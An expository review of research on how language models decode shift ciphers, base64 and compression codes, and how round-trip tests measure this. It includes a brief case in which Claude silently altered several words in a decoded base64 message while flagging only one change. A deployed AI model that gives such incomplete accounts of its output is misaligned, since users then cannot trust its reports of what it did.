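chance of the coded text given that answer × chance of that answer as ordinary text

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the code. For a perfect decoder, it would be zero for every answer except the true decoding, so the second factor could not change the result. A model that has learned the cipher from examples can only estimate the fit, so several answers have nonzero values and the second factor favors the more ordinary one.

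Suppose a sentence in ROT13 decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The last word is BJY in code, while "own" would be BJA. With invented numbers, a model might estimate a 90% chance of seeing BJY if the word is "owl" and a 5% chance if it is "own". The code then favours "owl" by 18 to 1. But if "own" is a thousand times more likely than "owl" to end that sentence, the combined odds favour "own" by about 56 to 1. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text will tend to behave as if it made this calculation, but they do not suggest that it actually does.

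The "owl" sentence comes from the researchers' own experiment, in which they replaced one word in each likely sentence with a similarly spelled word that made little sense there, then encoded the result in ROT13. GPT-4 decoded "owl" as "own", "otters" as "others" and "beige responsibility" as "big responsibility". Both models produced the likely word more often than the encoded word. This is stronger evidence than the drop from 51% to 13%, because the hypothesis predicted the specific wrong answer as well as the failure.

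The bias towards likely words grows as the model gets worse at applying the rule. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the likely sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, and at least half with ROT13. With every other shift it scored below 3%. These three shifts are also the most common in a large sample of web text. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, because a shift of two should be about as easy as a shift of one or three.

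With ROT13, GPT-4's wrong answers usually stayed close to the message, differing from it by an average of about three single-character changes. With a shift of ten, the average was 68, and some answers had nothing to do with the message. GPT-4 "decoded" one sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. With a shift of two, it turned a sentence about a decision and the political climate into one about decryption and a programming language. The instructions had mentioned decoding and a cipher, which made related words such as "decryption" more likely in that context, even though "decryption" is generally a rarer word than "decision".

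A fluent answer is therefore poor evidence that the model followed the cipher. Some of the worst decodings in the study were among the most fluent. FRIENDSHIP, in Ottenheimer's exchange with ChatGPT, may have been this kind of error.

The effect was smaller for encoding. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences in ROT13 and 11% of unlikely ones. The correct output is a string of nonsense in both cases, so a preference for ordinary English has less influence on it.

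McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts that mostly asked for the answer at once. They compared easy cases with hard ones and did not claim that the models could not solve the hard ones. A natural question was whether GPT-4 would stop favouring likely words if it first worked out each letter.

### Decoding one letter at a time

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on single words. Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Every test word had seven letters and consisted of a three-letter token followed by a four-letter one, so differences in tokenization could not explain the results. The researchers sorted the words into five groups according to how likely an older model, GPT-2, rated them. The likeliest group included "mariner" and "shrines",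 and the least likely consisted of strings such as "xcbrouw". They gave GPT-4 100 words from each group in all 25 shifts, or 12,500 coded words, and compared four prompts:

| Prompt | What GPT-4 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Give the word at once | 0% at most shifts |
| Letter by letter | Write each decoded letter, then the word | 32% on average |
| Arithmetic | Turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn it back | Better, but well short of perfect |
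| Numbers only | Do the same subtraction on a list of numbers | Nearly perfect |

The last task is the same cipher with numbers in place of letters. With a shift of 13, for example, 5 becomes 18, because 5 − 13 = −8 and the count wraps round at 26. GPT-4's near-perfect score shows that it could follow the rule and do the sums. The fairest comparison is with the arithmetic prompt, since the letter-by-letter prompt never spells out the subtraction. GPT-4 did worse even with that prompt, where the numbers stood for letters that had to form a word.

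Prabhakar and colleagues separated three influences on accuracy, including how likely the word was. When prompted to decode ROT13 letter by letter, GPT-4 correctly decoded 70% of the most likely words and 26% of the least likely. Writing out the letters raised accuracy but did not remove the gap.

The number of steps also affected accuracy, which fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. A decoder can undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter forward one place, so the shortest route for a shift of *n* is the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n* steps. GPT-4 seems to have used this shortcut, but it sometimes moved letters in one direction by the distance meant for the other. ChatGPT made a similar error in IULHKAP, where it moved the last three letters the right distance in the wrong direction.

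Memorisation also mattered. Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, which should have been the hardest because it takes the most steps by either route. This is presumably because ROT13 is so common online. Each of these factors had a clear effect of its own in a statistical model that included them all (p < 10⁻¹⁵). Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, the other models in the study, showed similar trends.

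### When the word departs from its own letters

The study also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote down with the word that it then gave as its answer. If the letters are S, T, A, Z, the answer should be STAZ, but a model drawn to likely words may write STAY. The counts below are out of 100 words in each row:

| Words | Shift | Letters right, word right | Letters right, word wrong | Letters wrong, word right | Letters wrong, word wrong |
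|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Likely | 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely | 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Unlikely | 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

With unlikely words and a shift of four, GPT-4 worked out all seven letters correctly 21 times but gave the wrong word in 14 of those cases. With likely words and the same shift, it made a mistake in the letters 74 times but still gave the right word in 34 of those cases. Across the four rows, the answer did not match the letters GPT-4 had worked out in at least 140 of 400 cases. The true figure may be higher, because the answer may also have differed from the letters in some of the cases in the last column.

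These changes often helped. If GPT-4 had simply joined up its letters, it would have decoded 16 of the likely words in ROT13, rather than 70. With unlikely words and a shift of four, though, the changes reduced the number of right answers from 21 to 8. Prabhakar and colleagues write that final answers were generally less accurate than the letters, but that is true of only this one of the four rows.

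A preference for ordinary words can't explain all the repairs, since GPT-4 also recovered 19 unlikely strings from faulty letters in ROT13, but only one with a shift of four. The researchers suggest that in ROT13 GPT-4 could either use the letters it had written or go straight from the coded text to the word using conversions it had memorised.

In another version, the researchers asked GPT-4 to think about each letter but write an asterisk in its place. Accuracy fell to roughly the level of the standard prompt. GPT-4 was evidently using the letters written in its context, but something else also influenced the final word.

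GPT-4o, a later model, made the same kind of error in Musawi and Lu's tests. Asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of three, it worked out every letter correctly, which should have given "rakibo zlmqwe", but it answered "ranker zlmqwe". It had replaced the first nonsense word with a real one but correctly decoded the second, which does not resemble any common English word.

Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write out a table matching each coded letter to its original before answering. The tables were accurate, but with a shift of six, its answers were right for only 10% of English words and no nonsense words. Finding no mistake in this kind of working therefore doesn't show that the answer is right.

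### A reasoning model with the same tendency

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave some of the earlier tests to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. o1 did far better on both kinds of answer, but the gap between them was no smaller in percentage points.

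OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning, but it reported how many tokens the reasoning used. The model tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely, which suggests that those cases were harder for it even when it got them right. It also used far more for a shift of 12 than for ROT13. Its accuracy was about the same for both shifts on the most likely sentences but higher for ROT13 on less likely ones, so the familiar cipher still had an advantage.

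Because the reasoning was hidden, the researchers could not tell how the preference for likely text affected the answers. It might have affected the individual steps, or the choice between lines of reasoning, since a line that ends in an ordinary sentence may look more plausible. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly expressed doubt about "rakibo zlmqwe", which it had decoded correctly, and this fits the second explanation. McCoy and colleagues proposed adding components that don't depend on probability, such as one that runs Python code.

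These studies cover models from 2023 and 2024, and their scores are weak evidence of how accurately current models decode. A preference for likely text should matter less as a model learns a cipher better, because fewer wrong answers will seem to fit the code, but it may still matter for unfamiliar codes. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to decode an unknown letter-substitution cipher without being told the language of the message. The model consistently guessed English when the message was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. Guessing the wrong language can't have been the only problem, because the model often recognised Polish and decoded it just as badly.

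### An unusual shift that works

The idea that models do best on common shifts has at least one odd exception. *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* (2025), posted on fi-le.net on 31 March, tested shifts far beyond the alphabet. Unicode is a standard that assigns a number to every character, such as 97 for "a". The test added a fixed amount to the number of each character in a message and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decode the resulting symbols without being told the amount or writing out any reasoning.

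Claude could often infer small shifts and undo them, and it did worse as the shifts grew. But its decoding was nearly perfect when the shift was 118,784, which turns English letters into symbols from Byzantine musical notation. A model's training data is unlikely to contain many English messages written this way.

Tokenization may explain the result. One public tokenizer splits almost all of these symbols into three tokens. The first two are always the same, and the third moves up by one with each letter of the alphabet. A model could ignore the first two and treat the third as a substitute for the letter. Claude failed when the shift was one or two larger, which fits the idea that it had learned one particular substitution. But Claude's tokenizer is not public, and the post doesn't explain why a model would have learned this code. The test also used only six messages for each shift. Even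 so, it suggests that how often a cipher appears online is an imperfect guide to how well a model will read it.

### How base64 works

Base64 is a better-known code that many models can read without a tool. *LLMs Understand Base64* argues that they learned it because many web pages contain base64, and understanding it helps predict the text on those pages.

The standard, which Josefsson (2006) set out in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, turns every three bytes into four characters. A byte is eight binary digits, or bits, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. The letters CTE are therefore 24 bits:

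01000011 01010100 01000101

The encoder divides the same 24 bits into four groups of six. Six bits can represent any number from 0 to 63, and the standard assigns a character to each number:

| Six bits | 010000 | 110101 | 010001 | 000101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 16 | 53 | 17 | 5 |
| Character | Q | 1 | R | F |

In Base64, CTE becomes Q1RF. Unlike in a shift cipher, no character of the code stands for a single letter. The "1", for example, contains the last two bits of C and the first four of T. A decoder also has to know where each group of four characters begins, so one missing character garbles everything after it in the same block.

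Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on *Base64Bench* (October 2025), encoding or decoding 75.9% of the texts perfectly without reasoning or tools. Models have since improved on at least some base64 tasks. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models recovered 86, 87 and 87 of the 87 base64 messages, respectively.

### CTENIDADE becomes CANDIDATE

A comment on the *Base64Bench* page gives an example of what a model may do with a damaged message. The commenter gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a long base64 text, a grandiose manifesto about a "Web" and its "Webweaver". It should have begun with a diamond symbol and the word CTENIDADE, but one Q was missing near the start:

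| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact text | 4p+Q | Q1RF | TklE | QURF |
| True decoding | ⟐ | CTE | NID | ADE |
| Damaged text | 4p+Q | 1RFT | klEQ | URFI |
| True decoding | ⟐ | unreadable | unreadable | unreadable |

A program that decodes four characters at a time reads the diamond correctly but then falls out of alignment. The second group, 1RFT, gives three bytes, of which only the last, an S, is a printable character. The posted text also contains spaces, which Josefsson's standard requires a decoder to reject unless instructed to ignore them.

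Claude returned several paragraphs of fluent English, most of it correct. Someone who wanted the gist would have learned far more from Claude than from the program. But its version began with "CANDIDATE V", where the text with the missing Q restored says "CTENIDADE V". Decoding the rest by hand turns up more changes:

| Encoded text | Claude's decoding |
|---|---|
| CTENIDADE | CANDIDATE |
| Sorce | Source |
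| nerfe | nerve |
| obit | orbit |
| Wab | Wab, with a note that it should probably be "Web" |
| patherns | patterns |
| thecrown | the crown |
| re-weaved | re-woven |

The commenter noticed that Claude had changed CTENIDADE and had corrected some of the typos but not others. Claude mentioned only one of the typos. The encoded text refers to "the obit of the Wab", which Claude gave as "the orbit of the Wab" with a note about the last word. The note is accurate, but it could mislead a reader into thinking that Claude had copied everything else exactly, when it had also changed "obit" to "orbit" without saying so.

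Claude did not correct every strange word. The message ends with a separate, undamaged block of base64 containing CTENIDADEVH, which Claude decoded letter for letter. It may have guessed more at the start because the missing Q had made the code harder to read. At the end, it may also have been helped by having already decoded a similar word, CTENIDAE, the name of a family of spiders. One conversation isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

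### What repair does to a round trip

Correcting "Sorce" helps a user who wants to read the message but can mislead one who wants to check the encoding. Suppose a model has to encode "own" in ROT13 and writes BJY instead of BJA. BJY decodes to "owl". If the model decodes it as "own", the result matches the original and the user never learns of the mistake.

The altered sentences in *Embers of Autoregression* come close to testing this situation. A correct encoding of "a bridge of their owl" is the same as an encoding of "a bridge of their own" with one letter wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 decoded such sentences to the likely word more often than the true one. If they had been checking encodings of the ordinary sentences with such errors, they would have reported a false match more often than they exposed the error. However, McCoy and colleagues did not have the models check their own encodings,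 and real slips would often produce a non-word instead of a different word.

Repair can also make a correct encoding look wrong. If the user meant "owl" and the model encoded it correctly, decoding it as "own" produces a mismatch. For unusual text, the check would then pass fewer correct encodings and more incorrect ones, so a match would be weaker evidence that the encoding is correct.

Starting a new conversation prevents copying, but the model can still repair errors using the patterns of ordinary English, just as the translation model in Oksanen's study could use the manufacturer's usual wording.

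Passwords, encryption keys and other random strings contain no ordinary wording for the model to restore. *Base64Bench* grew out of a case involving such a string. Gemini 2.5 Pro was writing a fictional transcript in which a program encoded a short record, including a key, in base64. No program ran, so Gemini generated the encoded text itself. *Base64Bench* reports that the text decoded to the correct time and a correct long identifier, but one underscore had become a hyphen and the key had many wrong characters. A reader could guess that the hyphen was a slip, but nothing in the key shows which characters are wrong, and a key with even one wrong character is useless.

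If a model decodes a random string in a new conversation, it can't mask an encoding error by restoring a familiar word. A match with the original string is much better evidence of correct encoding than it would be for an English sentence, because two independent sets of errors are unlikely to cancel out across a long string. A mismatch would still not show whether the encoding or the decoding had failed.

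## A benchmark of exact encoding and decoding: RoundTripCodeEval (2026)

The ciphers discussed so far replace each letter separately. Many everyday encodings, such as file compression, also require a running record of everything that came before. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) tested whether language models can keep such a record, using RoundTripCodeEval, a benchmark built on four lossless compression methods.

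Earlier round-trip tests of code did not require models to reproduce the original text exactly. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had models describe a program in English and then write the program again from that description. IdentityChain, by Min and colleagues (2024), tested whether a model's programs and specifications stayed consistent when it produced one from the other.

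### Four ways to compress AAAB

Run-length encoding replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and the run's length, so AAAB becomes A3, B1. Decoding reverses this by writing A three times and B once. If a model miscounts the first run and writes A4, B1, decoding that correctly gives AAAAB.

The other methods demand more:

- Lempel–Ziv–Welch coding, or LZW, replaces strings with numbers from a dictionary, so a model has to keep track of the entries that the method adds as it reads.
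- Arithmetic coding turns the whole text into one number by narrowing a range between 0 and 1 at each character, so a model has to calculate accurately with smaller and smaller fractions.
- Huffman coding gives common characters shorter strings of bits, so a model has to build a tree from the character counts, translate the text into bits and pack them into bytes.

Worked by hand with the benchmark's programs, AAAB becomes:

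| Method | Encoded text |
|---|---|
| Run-length | A3, B1 |
| LZW | 65, 256, 66 |
| Arithmetic | 0.16848 |
| Huffman | 224, with the table A = 1, B = 0 and four bits of padding |

In the LZW version, 65 and 66 are the standard numbers for A and B, and 256 is a new dictionary entry for AA. The arithmetic decoder also needs the character counts.

### Four tasks for each method

Maveli and colleagues generated 250 texts, including patterned strings, server logs, configuration files and small tables. The texts ranged from a few characters to several hundred. The researchers encoded each one with a correct program to produce an answer key.

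The models received Python code for the encoder or the decoder but could not run it. In two of the four tasks, they had to produce the encoded text, once by following the encoder and once by working backwards from the decoder. In the other two, they had to recover the original text, once by following the decoder and once by working backwards from the encoder.

The main comparison covers 15 freely downloadable models with 1 to 33 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. The strongest was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its exact-match scores, averaged over five attempts at each text, were:

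| QwQ-32B received | It had to produce | Run-length | LZW | Arithmetic | Huffman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and encoder | Encoded text | 32% | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| Original and decoder | Encoded text | 37% | 16% | 18% | 0% |
| Encoded text and decoder | Original | 26% | 9% | 2% | 4% |
| Encoded text and encoder | Original | 35% | 9% | 2% | 5% |

The run-length scores rise to between 53% and 67% if a text counts as solved when any of the five attempts is right. This is a fair measure of what the model can sometimes do, but a user who doesn't have the correct answer would still have to work out which attempt to trust.

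Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored close to zero on almost everything. Longer inputs were also harder. With run-length encoding, 18 of 19 models solved the string QWERTYUIOP, but no model solved any of several long strings of DNA letters.

Decoding was not clearly easier than encoding in RoundTripCodeEval, although Base64 tests had suggested that it is. On the best-of-five measure, models did better at running the decoder than at running the encoder in 18 of the 60 combinations of model and method, and worse in 22. The other 20 were ties, mostly with both scores at zero.

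The printed prompt for running the run-length decoder may have made that task harder than necessary. It told the model to match a stated output format, but that format was a list of characters and counts, which describes the encoder's output. The correct answer was ordinary text.

The prompts also told every model to verify its output "via a round-trip check" and correct itself before answering, but they forbade any explanation or reasoning in the answer. A reasoning model such as QwQ could do the check in its working, but a model that answers immediately could not write it out. QwQ still got about two-thirds of its run-length answers wrong. Maveli and colleagues did not compare prompts with and without the instruction to check, so it may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not make the answers reliable.

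### The zero on Huffman codes

No model produced a correct Huffman encoding by following the encoder. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini, a small model, produced one correct encoding in 1,250 attempts when given only the decoder.

Models may be able to write a working Huffman code despite these scores, because the same text can have several and the benchmark accepts only one. For AAAB, the benchmark's program assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. Swapping them gives an equally short code that also decodes correctly, but the packed byte becomes 16 instead of 224, so the benchmark would mark it wrong. When several characters are equally common, the expected answer also depends on the order in which the program stores them. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a model can follow a particular program exactly, but it is too strict for someone who only wants a compressed text that decodes correctly.

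When QwQ followed the encoder, its Huffman encodings also had an average similarity of 0.00% to the right answers. Even a wrong list of numbers would normally share some characters with the right list, so missing or badly formatted answers may explain part of the failure.

### Why nearly right answers score so differently

Maveli and colleagues measured edit similarity, which reverses the edit distance that Gilbert and colleagues used, so 100% means the texts are identical. QwQ averaged about 80% on every run-length task, but at most 37% of its answers were exactly right.

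Small errors in long answers produce this gap. If a model gets each symbol right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a 100-symbol answer will be about 99% similar to the correct one on average, but entirely right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Exact match and edit similarity can rank models differently. When running the LZW encoder, QwQ got 15.5% of its answers exactly right, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, another Alibaba model, got 4.6%. Yet QwQ's edit similarity was 37%, against 64% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Similarity between encoded texts also does not guarantee similarity after decoding, because one wrong LZW number can change the dictionary that the decoder builds for everything after it.

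Exact match can also credit wrong answers in this benchmark, because it ignores capitalization and accepts any decimal number within 0.001 of the correct one. For arithmetic coding, that tolerance is large enough to accept an encoding that decodes to the wrong text. If each letter and the end-of-text marker have a count of one, QWERTYUIOP encodes to about 0.529385. An answer of 0.53 would receive full credit, but the benchmark's decoder would turn it into QW.

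This may help explain why QwQ scored 13% when it ran the arithmetic encoder but only 2% when it ran the decoder. Maveli and colleagues attribute the difference to the more fragile calculations in decoding. That is plausible, but encoding also required only about three correct digits, while decoding required every letter to be correct.

Arithmetic coding of long texts is also a problem, because the benchmark's programs store each encoded text as an ordinary Python floating-point number, which holds about 16 significant digits. That is too few to identify most texts of more than 100 characters, so even the correct decoder could not recover them. Almost every model failed at arithmetic coding on texts of that length, but at least for decoding, those failures are weak evidence about the models' abilities.

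### Revision with access to the answer key

Maveli and colleagues also tried to improve QwQ's answers by having it revise them. In each of two rounds, the model first acted as a critic, listing faults in the draft, suggesting fixes and recommending whether to keep or revise it. If it recommended revision, it then acted as an editor and rewrote the draft. The model did not have the correct answer in either role.

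The published results cover arithmetic coding on part of the dataset. Accuracy rose in the first round of self-criticism, particularly on tasks that required working backwards, and then hardly changed. Maveli and colleagues conclude that self-criticism can fix formatting and shallow mistakes but not deeper errors in following the method.

But the procedure stopped as soon as a draft matched the answer key. A model checking its own work has no answer key, so it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts are right, and a round of revision would repair seven wrong drafts and spoil six right ones. A model working alone would finish with 31 right answers. With the answer key, the right drafts would not be revised, and the model would finish with 37. The measured gains are therefore probably larger than a user would see. Other research on self-correction has the same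 problem.

Other parts of the design made revision harder. The prompt prohibited the critic from inferring the expected answer, which ruled out recalculating the encoding, the most obvious way to check it. The settings also appear to have limited each response to 1,024 tokens, compared with 16,384 for the original answers, which leaves a reasoning model very little room to trace a long calculation. The experiment is therefore poor evidence for or against QwQ's ability to revise its answers without these restrictions.

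### Training on worked examples

In a third experiment, Maveli and colleagues trained a separate version of QwQ for each compression method, using between 87 and 98 correct worked examples per method. To make the examples, they ran the reference programs, recorded the value of each variable at every step and had another model turn the records into written reasoning.

The table compares the original model with the trained versions. It counts a text as solved if any of five attempts was right, and it uses the less random of the two settings that the researchers tried after training:

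| Task | Run-length | LZW | Arithmetic | Huffman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the encoder | 58% → 80% | 18% → 88% | 28% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Infer the encoding from the decoder | 67% → 86% | 19% → 88% | 42% → 85% | 0% → 0% |
| Run the decoder | 53% → 76% | 13% → 63% | 2% → 31% | 8% → 35% |
| Infer the original from the encoder | 61% → 86% | 15% → 63% | 3% → 23% | 11% → 50% |

Maveli and colleagues write that the trained models still fail to maintain high accuracy on all four tasks at once. This is true for arithmetic coding and Huffman coding but harsh for the run-length version, which solved at least 76% of the texts on every task. The LZW version also reached at least 75% on all four with the more random setting. No version came close to perfect, and these scores count the best of five attempts, so a single attempt would have done worse.

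The scores may be based on very few texts. For example, 30.77% and 23.08% are what a model would score with four and three correct answers out of 13. The original scores came from larger sets, so the gains are only approximate. If the trained models were tested on texts from the same pool of 250, some of those texts may also have been nearly identical to training examples, because the pool contains configuration files that differ only in a version number.

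The failure on Huffman encoding could also have a mundane cause. Training cut off each example after 2,048 tokens, but examples could be as long as 32,768 characters, which is roughly four times that limit in ordinary English. The model may therefore never have been trained on the end of the longest calculations.

### Does failure mean a lack of coherence?

In the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, Maveli and colleagues conclude that current models lack "the internal coherence required for trustworthy code reasoning". The most direct test of coherence would be a round trip in which a model decodes text that it encoded itself.

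In RoundTripCodeEval's decoding tasks, the model starts from the correct encoded text that the reference program produced, even if the model's own encoding of the same text was wrong. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a model can decode its own encoding. The paper's abstract says that models often pass the separate tasks but fail the combined round trip, yet the paper's results include only scores for the separate tasks.

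We can't work out from the separate scores how often a full round trip would succeed. QwQ ran the run-length encoder correctly in 32% of attempts and the decoder in 26%, so it could get both steps right anywhere from 0% to 26% of the time, depending on how often it failed on the same texts in both directions. A round trip could also succeed more often than that if errors in the two steps cancelled out, as with CAT and GEX. A model that always used the same wrong shift would be self-consistent but would score zero on a benchmark that used the correct one.

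Because the test starts from the correct encoded text, the model can't succeed by copying an earlier phrase from its context, and a mistake in encoding can't cancel a mistake in decoding. A high score would therefore be good evidence that a model can both encode and decode.

There is also some evidence that QwQ could relate encoding to decoding. A model that could follow code but not reverse it should do worse when given the decoder and asked to encode, or given the encoder and asked to decode. QwQ did slightly better on these tasks in seven of the eight comparisons and scored zero either way in the eighth. Some other models did show this weakness. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 24% of the run-length texts when given the decoder but only 11% when given the encoder. All these comparisons are hard to interpret because the four methods are well known. A model might recognise run-length encoding from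 either program and apply what it had learned in training, without reversing anything.

Ordinary slips over many steps could explain most of the results equally well. Accuracy fell as texts grew longer, much as a person who knows how to do long division makes more mistakes with longer numbers, and QwQ's wrong run-length answers were often close to correct. Maveli and colleagues do make a good case that tokenization isn't the whole problem. QwQ and Qwen2.5-Coder are the same size and use the same tokenizer, but QwQ did much better at arithmetic coding, probably because it was trained for reasoning.

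### Stronger models and more training

The 15 models are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026, so their scores are not a good estimate of how current models would do. GPT-5, for instance, recovered 91.3% of expressions in *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), though that round trip only had to preserve meaning.

The closest evidence on how newer models handle tasks that require exact output comes from simpler tasks. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on copying strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and on turning lists of measurements into Python lists. All of the models failed to copy a substantial share of the strings correctly, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer strings.

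The researchers chose strings with many repeated parts, so these rates do not apply to ordinary text. In another test, they repeated a short block until it filled 1,000 symbols, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied less accurately when more of the repetition was left intact. Wen and colleagues think that a model looks for an earlier passage like the one it has just written, then copies whatever came next. If many passages look alike, it can easily continue from the wrong one. This mechanism resembles the token induction heads that help models reproduce text from their context. It would also make long, repetitive strings difficult to encode.

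Larger training efforts are more encouraging than the small experiment with QwQ. Meta trained its Code World Model on records of Python programs running. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports that this training raised an 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy at predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the intermediate states of programs and improved more at working backwards from a function's output to its input than at predicting the output. Neither result involves compression, but together they make it unlikely that the QwQ experiment, with a few dozen examples, showed the limit of what such training can do.

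In practice, it would be simpler to run the code. The benchmark's prompts already contain a correct encoder or decoder, and a computer can run either in a fraction of a second. Using a tool would remove calculation errors, but the copying results suggest that the model may still change a character if it has to write the text into its request to the tool. The program would then encode the wrong text. Passing the original file directly to the program avoids this.

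## Round trips through ordinary language (2026)

RoundTripCodeEval counted a decoding as correct only if it reproduced the original data exactly. In ordinary language, many sentences can express the same thing and one sentence can have several readings, so it is even harder than with a cipher to tell which step of a failed round trip went wrong. A 2026 study of word problems tried to identify the faulty step. Another, on probability words, calculated how good a round-trip score has to be to be meaningful.

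### From an expression to a word problem

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, published in September 2026, researchers at Apple had one model, the writer, turn an arithmetic expression into a word problem. Another model, the reader, had to recover the expression from the word problem alone. For (3 + 4) × 2, a good word problem might be:

> A bakery bakes 3 loaves in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. It sells each loaf for 2 dollars. How much does it earn?

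A bad one might be:

> A bakery bakes 3 loaves in the morning. In the afternoon it bakes 4 trays of 2 loaves each. How many loaves does it bake?

The bad version is just as fluent, but it describes 3 + 4 × 2, which is 11 instead of 14. As with GEX, decoding it correctly exposes the error, and only a second mistake could recover the original.

A program compared the expressions by algebra, so 2 × (4 + 3) would count as a correct recovery of (3 + 4) × 2. With plain numbers, 10 + 4 would also pass, since both equal 14. Most quantities in the real test were letters, which makes the check much stricter, because an expression equivalent to (A + B) × C has to give the same result whatever the letters stand for.

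Sixteen models each wrote word problems for 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations, and all sixteen then read them. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and filtered out word problems that contained notation such as "A + B", so that the writing model couldn't simply repeat the expression for the reading model to copy. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* had already noted this loophole. The filter let minus signs through because they look like hyphens, so some scores may be slightly too high.

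### Which side failed

When a model reads its own word problems, one score has to cover two skills. Gemma-3-27B, a freely downloadable Google model, recovered only 4.3% of the expressions from its own problems. It might have been a bad writer, a bad reader or both. Its results with other partners help to settle the question:

| Reader | Problems written by Gemma-3-27B | Problems written by GPT-5 |
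|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Gemma's main problem was clearly its writing, since it recovered more than half of the expressions from GPT-5's problems, while the strongest readers recovered almost none from Gemma's. In the GPT-5 column, scores on the same texts ranged from 1.9% to 92.9% depending on the reader, so a weak model's failure to decode a text is very little evidence about the quality of the encoding.

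Translation researchers had tried something similar after critics objected that a round trip tests two systems at once. In *SemMT* (2020), they compared each half of the trip with the output of other translation programs, assuming that a translation unlike all the others is more likely to be wrong.

The Apple results are also some evidence against the idea that models have private dialects, as Fodor believed of GPT-4, since a private dialect should give each model a clear advantage on its own texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro read GPT-5's problems slightly better than GPT-5 did, and among the smaller models it hardly mattered whether writer and reader came from the same family.

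Training can create such an advantage, though. The researchers trained ten of the smaller models on about 3,600 examples of writing and reading word problems. Afterwards Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest, recovered 61.8% of the expressions from its own problems but only about 9% from those written by the other nine, for an average of 14.1% across all ten. It had apparently learned to read little beyond its own phrasing. That phrasing was not a private code, since the other models recovered about half of the expressions from its problems. Its score on its own problems therefore greatly overstated how well it could read problems written by other models.

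### A rule for assigning blame

If at least one of the sixteen readers recovered the expression, the researchers judged the word problem sound and attributed any failures to the other readers. If none did, they attributed all sixteen failures to the writer. They also counted how many readers gave the same wrong answer. If most return 3 + 4 × 2, for example, the word problem probably describes that expression clearly. If the answers all differ, it is probably garbled.

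By this rule, writers caused 73.6% of the 392,276 errors. The share ranged from 99.9% for Qwen3-0.6B to 3.1% for GPT-5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 9.8%. About half of the round trips that began with GPT-5 failed, but in nearly every case another reader recovered the same expression. The published figures imply that all sixteen readers failed on only about 38 of GPT-5's 2,450 problems.

In one example, GPT-5 described 1 − 9 as "taking 9 away from 1", and Qwen3-14B decoded this as 9 − 1. Other readers got it right, so under the rule the error counted as Qwen's, which seems fair. As in the cipher experiments, the model gave a more ordinary answer than the one in the text.

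The overall figure of 73.6% depends heavily on which models took part. Twelve of the sixteen writers were fairly small, and a problem that no model can read adds sixteen errors to the writers' total. A sound problem adds only one error for each reader that misses it.

### Do the readers fail independently?

The rule can wrongly clear a writer if one reader happens to guess the expression from a bad text. It can also wrongly blame a writer if every reader misses a sound one. The study estimates the chance of wrongful blame with a formula:

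chance that all readers miss a sound problem = (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*₁₆)

Here *f*₁ is the share of sound problems that the first reader recovers, *f*₂ is the share that the second recovers, and so on. The shares run from 6.4% for Qwen3-0.6B to 82.0% for GPT-5. The product is 0.00000045, so the researchers expected fewer than one wrongly blamed problem in the whole study.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the readers fail independently. The researchers call this assumption optimistic but consider the panel diverse enough for the error to be negligible. Their own figures allow a test, because they repeated the analysis with smaller panels. There were 14,232 problems that at least one of the sixteen readers recovered. The formula predicts how many of these a smaller group should miss entirely, and the published rates imply how many it did miss:

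| Group of readers | Predicted if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| The four strongest models | 24 | about 1,030 |
| The other twelve | 4 | about 1,090 |

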